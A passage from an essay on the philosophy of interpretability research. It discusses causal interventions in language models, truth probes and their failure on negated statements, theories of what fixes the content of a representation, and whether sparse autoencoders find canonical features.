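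Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, applied a similar logic to a model's internals. They trained a transformer on two versions of Othello that had the same rules but assigned the tokens to different squares. They then found the directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" in each version. The two sets of directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation of all the directions in a layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions reach only 0.68 after such a rotation.

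The researchers also used the rotation to intervene on the model. They gave it moves from the ordinary version, rotated its activations at one layer, and checked whether it then predicted the right moves for the scrambled version. It did so almost perfectly whichever layer they rotated, except the last. Without the rotation, its predictions were much worse than random guessing. The model thus encoded the board in the same way for both sets of tokens, apart from a rotation. The comparison with the colour test is imperfect, since Chawla and colleagues trained their model on both versions, whereas Patel and Pavlick's model had to pick up the rotated colours from 60 examples.

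### Swapping "Texas" for "California"

Researchers can check what Othello-GPT encodes against a real board, but most outputs of a production model have no comparable reference. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead used attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku to form hypotheses, then tested them by intervening on the model.

The model answers "Austin" to the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it does so through an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A look-up table might instead store "Austin" directly beside "Dallas" and "capital".

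To test this, the researchers ran the model on a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features for California became active. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in their place. The model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople". Some replacements that weren't American states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this mechanism.

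The researchers made these changes in Claude itself, not in the substitute network from which they had taken the features. A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the results, because the answer followed the replacement even though every prompt still contained "Dallas". But the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to the features that promote "Austin", so the model may combine the intermediate step with something like a stored link.

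It is harder to say how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs covered only part of the mechanism. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. A method can also miss an intermediate step that exists, so the result doesn't mean that the model used memorised answers for the other three quarters.

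### How an intervention can mislead

In all these experiments, researchers change an internal state, and the output changes as though the model had represented something else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen even when the model doesn't normally use that state.

Suppose a layer's activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, but it is always 0 in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. Another route through the model determines the verb, adding 1 to the score of "are" over "is" for plural subjects and subtracting 1 for singular ones. The full score is this 1 or −1 plus twice the second number.

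A researcher now patches parts of the vector from a plural sentence, (1, 0), into a run on a singular sentence, (−1, 0):

| What the researcher patches | Resulting vector | Score of "are" over "is" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | is |
| First number | (1, 0) | −1 | is |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | −1 | is |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | −1 | is |
| Component along the diagonal (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | are |

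Patching the diagonal component adds (1, 1) to the vector. The size of this change depends on the disconnected direction, the only one that differs between the sentences, and the change affects the output through the dormant direction. A researcher who patched only the diagonal would conclude that it represents grammatical number, even though patching the whole vector has no effect.

Harding's conditions don't exclude this case. A probe for number reads the first entry, which moves from −1 to 0, closer to "plural". The verb changes as expected, and the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same because the second entry never varied with anything. Her advice to prefer the smallest change that works is more helpful. Raising only the first entry by 1 has the same effect on the probe and is a smaller change than the diagonal move, but it doesn't change the verb.

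Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, both when the model identified which of two people received something and when it recalled facts. They also presented a case in which patching along a direction succeeded, where earlier work on the circuit had already indicated which part of the model to patch.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the directions. Their complaint about the definition has some merit, since a direction computed from average vectors will nearly always have some part that later layers ignore, and this alone doesn't make it the wrong direction. But both sides can agree that the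 diagonal in the table is a mistake, and that comparing it with a patch of the whole vector reveals this.

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike. Preventing either one would not have saved the house, though both were causes. Models often have this kind of redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which later components partly made up for attention heads that researchers had removed.

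A similar puzzle occurs in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change seems to disrupt other circuits as well as the region's own function. The effect of an intervention on a bird or a transformer therefore depends on how the rest of the system responds.

### What causal evidence licenses

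Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the three kinds of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Kind of question | Example | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
| Interventional | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
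| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this run |

The evidence in each row of the table doesn't support the claims in the rows below it. For instance, activations may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both. An intervention can rule this out, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work on new kinds of prompt.

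The probes for Othello-GPT show that the board can be decoded, and the edits show that changing that encoding changes the predicted moves. The successful swap in the Texas experiment supports a claim about one kind of prompt but provides little evidence about others.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the output, but that result may fit several accounts of the component's role. To choose between these accounts, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting before the experiment which quantities should change, how, and which should stay the same. The Othello edits fit this recommendation unusually well because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves each edit should add or remove. Most language tasks lack rules this precise.

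What researchers can establish also depends on which interventions they have tried. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You can't tell which is which by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. In the two-dimensional example, the equivalent test was patching the whole vector. Until researchers try it, the evidence fits both the hypothesis that the layer controls the verb and the hypothesis that the layer normally doesn't affect it.

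Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Yetman is more optimistic, because with a language model "we *do* effectively have a time machine". We can rerun the same prompt with a different internal state and see what happens. Yetman is right about changes that the researcher specifies number by number, since the second run shows their effect. But "BERT would have accepted the sentence if it had represented 'waltzes' as a noun" doesn't specify any numbers. Many vectors might count as representing the word as a noun, and they may not all lead to the same label, so a researcher who tries one of them has tested only part of the claim.

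## What fixes the content of a representation

An intervention can show that a model uses an internal state without showing what the state stands for. Jerry Fodor posed this problem for minds in 1987, and Landau and Keren apply it to machine learning. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever you see a dog, and one evening it also occurs when you see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that you mistook the horse for a dog. But if the state stands for whatever it covaries with, it stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", and you made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A similar difficulty arises even when you do see a dog, because the state also covaries with dog-like shapes and with the pattern of light that a dog casts on the retina.

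Facchin puts the problem in terms of probabilities in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. Suppose that when a certain state occurs, you are looking at a dog 90 per cent of the time and a horse the other 10 per cent. If a state represents only what it guarantees, this one can't represent "dog", but it can represent "dog or horse". The philosopher Fred Dretske later required only that the state make its content more probable. "Dog" then qualifies, but if horses are 2 per cent of the animals you meet, so does "horse", because the state raises its probability from 2 to 10 per cent. Dretske therefore added that the state must be *supposed* to indicate its content, which leaves us to explain why it is supposed to indicate that content.

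Directions in a transformer have the same problem. Suppose a direction is strongly active in passages about dogs. In the training text, such passages usually contain the word "dog", concern pets, and mention leads and vets, so the direction's activity correlates with all of these to some degree. Harding's control condition helps only with rival properties that a researcher has thought of.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a vector's content might depend on its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. Philosophers have developed theories of each kind. The search for a state that represents truth is a good test case for these theories.

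### Truth and the word "not"

If researchers could find a state in a model that registers whether a statement is true, they could compare it with the model's output and perhaps detect lies. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B. On topics left out of the probes' training data, accuracy ranged from 69 to 97 per cent.

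They then tried negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. They list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". More data can eliminate some of these, but researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and those tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify.

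Yetman replies that "not all correlations are spurious", and that a probe that succeeds by detecting a property correlated with truth still shows that the state carries information about truth. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain processes what they carry as information about objects. This is a good defence of the claim that the state carries information about truth, at least for statements without "not", but it doesn't show that the state's content is truth. In the visual example, the information seems to count as being about objects because of how the rest of the brain uses it. Yetman leaves open how content is determined.

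Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed new datasets partly in response to the failure on negation. They suggested that a model might encode both truth and close association, such as that between Paris and France. To see how this could mislead a probe, suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city and country are closely associated and −2 if they aren't. A simple probe's direction is the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. That direction is (2, 4) if the training data has no negated statements and (2, 0) if it includes them.

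| Statement | Vector | Reading along (2, 4) | Reading along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

If positive readings mean "true", the first probe misclassifies both negated statements, even though the vectors contain the information needed to classify them correctly. So when a truth probe fails on negation, that is weak evidence that the model has no state for truth.

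Marks and Tegmark's results with LLaMA-2 fit this account. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites generally performed better on other datasets. In the 13-billion and 70-billion parameter models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

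They also separated truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, a completion that makes the statement false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 for negated statements about cities. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, particularly where the correlation was negative. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the data using classifiers given only the wording of the statements, and found that these classifiers performed close to chance on most of the truth datasets.

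The interventions are harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark gave the model statements about Spanish words to label TRUE or FALSE and added a truth direction to its activations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a truth direction derived from statements about cities and their negations moved the answers for false statements 85 per cent of the way to those for true ones. A direction derived from *likely text* moved them 70 per cent of the way, even though it was a poor guide to truth in general. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for these Spanish statements, so testing interventions only on them can't separate the two properties.

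Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief. Separating them would require statements that most people get wrong and the model gets right. Azaria and Mitchell's data included "Humans have five senses", labelled as true, although humans have more than five. A probe for common belief might do better on that statement than a probe for truth.

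Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the layer also affects whether truth probes work on negated statements. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked nearly all false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10 per cent for one that doesn't reverse. The two were equal by layer 12, and in later layers the second accounted for more. The model seems to compute association first and then combine it with "not". This pattern doesn't explain the failure in LLaMA 30B, where Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60, but they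 also used an older model, a different kind of probe and less uniform statements.

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Truth directions were much less reliable for these statements and for arithmetic than for simple facts. So another possible content for these directions, besides "true", is roughly "agrees with a fact the model has stored".

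### Functions and the layers that use a state

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan developed in 1984, use functions of this kind to explain what a state is, in Dretske's phrase, "supposed to" indicate. On these theories, a state represents what its function is to indicate, or to enable the system to respond to. If your dog state exists because it helped you deal with dogs, it represents dogs, so when a horse in poor light triggers it, the state misrepresents the horse as a dog.

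In a language model, training takes the place of evolution. It adjusts the weights to improve predictions, so we can ask how a given state helped the model predict. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest an answer for truth. True statements tend to occur together, as do false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is processing can predict what follows more accurately. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations, which further improved its predictions.

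A truth direction would be useful because it indicates whether the rest of the text will be accurate, but this doesn't establish that its content is "true". Its function might equally be to indicate a reliable source, and a generally reliable encyclopedia can contain a false sentence. To choose between the two, a teleosemanticist would have to know which condition explains the improvement in training, and ordinary text may contain few cases where they differ.

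Teleosemantic theories differ over which part of a system matters for what a state represents. Karen Neander emphasises the mechanism that produces the state, while Millikan emphasises the mechanisms that consume it, or use it to do something. When a frog snaps at a fly, Neander's view favours the content "small dark moving thing", because that is what the frog's visual system picks out. Millikan's view favours "food", since food is what makes snapping worthwhile. In a transformer, earlier layers produce a state and later layers consume it.

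*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a mismatch between producer and consumer. In the base version of the Apertus model, before instruction tuning, probes could perfectly decode whether negated statements about geography were true. But when researchers asked the model to judge these statements, its answers tended to rank false ones above true ones. On a scale where zero is chance and negative scores mean a reversed ranking, the probe scored 4.54 and the answers scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers also scored 4.54, and the probe's score in the fully tuned model was still 4.54.

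On a producer-based view, the state could have represented truth all along, even if the base model used it incorrectly. On a consumer-based view, it didn't represent truth for the task of judging statements until tuning produced layers that used it that way, though it might still have represented truth for another purpose, such as predicting the next sentence. The base model resembles an example from Levinstein and Herrmann, in which you forecast share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. Your forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he tells you, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe can extract the truth from a model whose later layers do something else with the same vector.

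In Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, a representation's content depends on correlational information that helps explain how a system performs its task functions. Harding summarises these as outcomes that the system produces robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. The information must also explain the performance directly, rather than through a correlation with something else. For example, if a state correlates with both truth and association with France, but the latter helps the system only because it goes with truth, the state represents truth.

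If a state's content depends on what explains success at a task, a state that tracks association has different contents for different tasks. When the task is to label statements TRUE or FALSE, association explains success only where it coincides with truth, so the state represents truth and misrepresents "Paris is not in France". When the task is to predict the next word, association explains success directly. "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in", so favouring it is correct.

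A model that has gone through both kinds of training may therefore have two task functions, and Harding notes that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt could stabilise others. Researchers can avoid these questions by stipulating the task, as Harding does, but then they can't use the task to discover which content the state really has.

Shea also requires the correlation to hold for a single reason and not by coincidence. Harding takes a probe's success on unseen data as evidence of this. The experiments on truth show that this success depends heavily on which unseen data are tested. A probe that generalises from sentences about Paris to sentences about Tokyo may still fail on sentences containing "not".

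People who agree on a representation's function can still disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose the training text contained so few negations that association was an excellent guide to truth, and a researcher then tests the model only on negated statements. The early layers work as they did in training, and only the inputs have changed. As Harding points out, such cases usually don't count as misrepresentation on Neander's version of teleosemantics, but they can on Shea's.

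### A model without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy, Swampman, behaves exactly as the original would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, his states have no functions, and on classical teleosemantics they represent nothing.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly BERT's trained weights. The random model would label "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, as BERT did, and every probe and intervention would give the same result in both models. But if a representation's content depends entirely on its history, only the trained model could have misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

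This is awkward for anyone who wants content to explain outputs, since whatever explains the mistake in one model should explain it in the other. Someone who thinks a model's history determines its content can answer that the random model makes no mistake, because nothing has determined what it is supposed to do. That answer seems right if the model is a file of numbers that nobody uses, but it is less convincing once somebody uses the file to check grammar.

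According to Landau and Keren, Shea replies to the original case that Swampman starts without settled content but acquires it as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback. The random model wouldn't acquire content this way, because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. But Harding mentions that functions might also come from selection among whole models, since people keep using models that work and abandon those that don't. If developers kept the random model because it was good at grammar, its states might acquire functions without its weights changing.

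Ordinary copies don't raise this difficulty, since they come from a trained model. But if history fixes content, researchers can't use the weights and activations alone to determine what a state represents. They also need to know what the model learned from and what training rewarded.

### Roles and structure inside the model

Conceptual role semantics holds that a state has its content because of how it relates to other states in the system, not because of its history. A state would represent plurality if "keys" and "children" produce it, a singular subject prevents it, and it leads to "are" and "they". Swampman and the random copy of BERT would then have the same contents as the originals. Harding reports that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and separately Ellie Pavlick, have recommended this approach for language models.

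One method of finding truth directions relies on the logical role of negation. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this method, contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. The probe has to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1, and it has to be confident about each. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on LLaMA 30B and got accuracies of only 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which was enough to satisfy both requirements.

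A better way of hiding the negation from the probe might fix this, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object in principle. Being believed by most people satisfies the same requirements, at least on matters where people have opinions, because most people don't believe both a statement and its negation. Adding more rules of probability would exclude some such properties but not all. In a later paper, they give four conditions for a state to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

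More generally, the theory needs something beyond the internal relations between states to determine what they represent. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged, so a legal game stays legal if every move is replaced with the move on the opposite square. In a network that tracks the board, the states for the corners A1 and H8 could therefore have matching roles, and only their connection to the tokens "A1" and "H8" would distinguish them. Pavlick adds a causal account of reference to the theory. Others extend roles beyond the system to its inputs and surroundings, which the philosopher Ned Block argued amounts to the same thing.

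Theories of structural representation compare internal states to a map. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines the correspondence as follows. There is a function f from vehicles to things in the world and, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂,

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

where V is a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things. On a map, for instance, V might be "is above" and H "is north of".

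Such correspondences are easy to find. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat, and off when there isn't. The cell's on state corresponds to ultrasound and its off state to ordinary noise. The relation "fires 50 times as fast as" between the two states also corresponds to the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of" between the two sounds. The cricket escapes bats because of this correspondence, so the cell seems to qualify as a map, though one that covers only two conditions.

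Artiga thinks this result depends on what it means to use a structure. The cricket uses each state of the cell separately. Someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map uses the dots as well as the distances and directions between them. If we require a system to use the relations as well as the individual vehicles, the cricket's cell no longer qualifies.

Researchers could test a language model for this stricter kind of use. Suppose the vectors for European cities lie in roughly the positions the cities have on a map. If later layers use Madrid's vector only to retrieve "Spain", they don't use the distances between vectors. A researcher could move Madrid's vector closer to Paris's while preserving the information about countries. If the model's outputs then placed Madrid closer to Paris than Berlin is, and still in Spain, that would be good evidence that the model uses the distances.

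Facchin argues that even this sort of condition doesn't distinguish representations from detectors. He maintains that some simple receptors meet every condition of Paweł Gładziejewski's account of structural representation, the most demanding he knows. He compares receptors to a gun's firing pin, whose position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin for that reason, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Artiga is less dismissive of the stricter definitions, but doubts that structure makes the states that meet them representations, since the added conditions may do so instead.

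The activity of the pancreas's beta cells rises with blood sugar, so they have a structural correspondence in the weak sense. This weakens Poldrack's suggestion that a structural requirement would exclude them. Only the stricter version of the requirement has much chance of doing so.

### Text and the world

The causal chain from a dog to a language model is longer than the one from a dog to a brain. Somebody sees a dog and writes a sentence, and the model processes its tokens. An activation vector covaries with the tokens and, less closely, with dogs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how such a vector could be about anything beyond text.

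"The Vector Grounding Problem" adapts a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 for AI programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who knew no other language could not learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They could look up one string of characters and find another, but never discover what any of them refers to. The vectors of a language model are less arbitrary than such symbols, because training places the vectors of words with similar uses near each other, but similarity of use is still a relation among words.

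Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people call grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They think only referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it refers to, matters for this problem. Relational grounding comes from the relations among words or internal states, and a dictionary has plenty of it without any referential grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives the two kinds equal attention.

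Their solution relies on functions that come from a history of learning. According to Harding's summary, they hold that a model's task can ground content about the world only if the task involves the world, and that tuning encourages models to perform such tasks. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. In pretraining, "Sydney" is the correct continuation of "The capital of Australia is" whenever that is the next word in the text. If raters check the facts, the correct answer is "Canberra", because Canberra is the capital.

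For the same reason, they deny that images or a body would be necessary or sufficient. A model can learn from pictures by predicting whether a picture and a caption were paired in its training data. Success depends on the dataset, so a caption that misdescribes a picture still counts as the right match if the two were paired there.

The weak point of the appeal to human feedback is that raters reward answers they believe. Training may therefore stabilise states that indicate what raters accept, which leaves "commonly believed" as a rival to "true" as the content of those states. A defender can reply that raters who check their facts are sensitive to the world, and that the model inherits this sensitivity. But the people who wrote the pretraining text were often sensitive to the world too, which makes it harder to explain why tuning should make the difference. *Meaning and understanding in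 large language models* (2023) points out that Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves accept that some models can achieve referential grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

Harding gives reasons for setting aside the question of whether models can represent the world. If they can, we still have to find out which features of it they represent. If they can't, explanations that mention representations are still useful, and we need an account of how to identify and manipulate the states those explanations refer to. The properties in her examples, such as being a noun, can also be understood as properties of language, so nothing outside the text has to fix them.

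This is reasonable for "waltzes" but less clear for the features labelled "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The swap made the model answer "Sacramento", which we would expect whether the features stood for the states or for two groups of names that occur together in text. A researcher who only wants to predict or change the output doesn't need to decide between these interpretations, but someone who wants to know whether the model is right about *Texas* does.

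### When different models agree

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests another reason to think that models represent the world. It holds that models grow more alike because they are converging on a representation of the same reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Landau and Keren object that the disjunction problem applies to several models as much as to one. Two brains may both enter their dog states at the sight of a horse in poor light, so their agreement doesn't help us decide whether those states stand for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog.

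They accept a weaker reading, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. This could be true whether that structure belongs to the world or to the way people write about and photograph it.

The measurements may also overstate the convergence. Landau and Keren describe a follow-up by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with model size, so larger models can look more alike by chance. When Gröger's group controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. The group found more modest agreement on local structure relevant to particular tasks, which they call an Aristotelian view, in contrast to the Platonic one.

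Even agreement between models that survives such controls can't settle what a truth direction represents. If every large model had one and all of them gave the same readings, the directions might be tracking what is true, or they might be tracking what most people believe, since the models learned from text that people wrote.

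## Whether a network has one correct set of features and circuits

Theories of content take a vehicle, such as a direction or a neuron, as given and try to explain what it stands for. But researchers pick out the vehicles when they decide how to divide up a network, and another method may divide it differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector as "blue" plus "square", and another describes it just as accurately with a single "blue square" feature. It isn't obvious which description captures what the model represents, or whether we have to choose.

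Many researchers write as though a network had one correct set of features and circuits, which Williams and colleagues call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. They find it in Bereska and Gavves, who describe much of the field as a search for "the true, disentangled features", and in another review, where the goal is to divide networks along their natural boundaries. Part of the assumption's appeal is practical. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that researchers who could list every feature in a model might be able to check that it will never lie. The list would have to be complete and reflect the model, not just the method that produced it.

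Claims about what a model represents also seem to assume that the network has one correct set of features and circuits. In Harding's sense of representation, a state helps explain an output because it stands for some property. If another decomposition fits equally well but has no state for that property, the explanation seems to depend on the researcher's choice of decomposition as well as on the model.

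### Larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues noticed that one entry in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. For example, one entry in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, separate entries responded to the letters, the digits, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is harmless if larger dictionaries only add detail, as a list of breeds adds detail to "dog".

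Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Most of their autoencoders used activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 dictionary entries.

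Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding entries to it from a larger one. An entry with new information should make the smaller dictionary's reconstructions more accurate. An entry that repeats existing information should make them worse, because the reconstruction then includes the same thing twice. Both happened when they added entries from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768. The larger dictionary had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these tended to improve the reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

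A larger dictionary can also merge entries instead of splitting them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The training penalty therefore favours the nine entries, although they contain no more information than the six.

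To test whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It described each direction as a sum of about four directions from its own list of 2,304. For example, it described the direction for Albert Einstein as a mixture of science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the direction from five options 73 per cent of the time.

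This is good evidence that many entries in large dictionaries are partly combinations. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and the unexplained part may include whatever distinguishes a state for Einstein from one for Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. So the result doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks a state for Einstein in particular. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task.

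### Different random seeds

The same method can also give different answers with the same dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on activations from the small language model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The researchers paired off the entries of the two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its direction and the weights that detect it each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

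Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared between the two dictionaries. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30 per cent. When Pythia dictionaries were trained from nine different seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched entries had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

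Larger dictionaries overlapped less with one another than smaller ones did, though one might expect the opposite if dictionaries were converging on a true set of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses. Their result also fits a milder explanation, in which large dictionaries all contain the important features and differ in the rest.

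*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this milder explanation. The team trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed and a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About half of the entries reappeared nearly every time, and about a tenth almost never did. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and dictionary sizes were different, and Gerasimov's group compared only the directions.

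The unstable entries mattered much less than the stable ones. Removing them had little effect on the reconstructions or on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many because these were active less often. Many seemed to respond to spelling, since the word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries.

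The unstable entries also occupied roughly the same subspace whatever the seed. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in all directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 nearly every time, but an entry for a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The entries for those 20 features still lay in the plane, but their directions within it differed from one autoencoder to the next. Gerasimov's group does not claim that this explains every unstable entry in a real model.

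Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a dictionary is right, because a method can make the same arbitrary choice every time. In the study, autoencoders that use the simple penalty on total strength had almost no unstable entries, but their reconstructions were less accurate than those of the main type, which keeps only the 64 strongest entries for each input.

### Features that need a plane

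A model may also have features that no single direction can capture. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in separate circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday.

In an idealised version, each day is a point on a circle, about 51 degrees from the next. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Moving forward two days means rotating the point by about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday. Neither coordinate has a sensible label by itself. The first, for example, is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. We could rotate the axes by any angle and describe the same circle with different coordinates. The point in the plane represents the day, so no particular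 pair of axes is the one the model really uses.

A sparse autoencoder has to describe the plane with single directions. It could use one dictionary entry for each day or a smaller number that overlap, and the choice may depend on the random seed. The resulting dictionaries would have different entries but describe the same representation.

It is less clear whether points on the circle between the days mean anything. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday might stand for late on Tuesday, or the surrounding text might just have shifted the vector. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests this on nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary text that end in a weekday. The test replaces the last word with each of the seven days in turn and subtracts the average of the seven vectors, which removes any shift that the context causes in all seven. If a point then moves back to its own day, its earlier position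 reflected the context, not the time. The paper favours separate spokes over a continuous ring. Researchers who agree that the vehicle is a plane can therefore still disagree about which positions in it have content.

### Networks that have learned nothing

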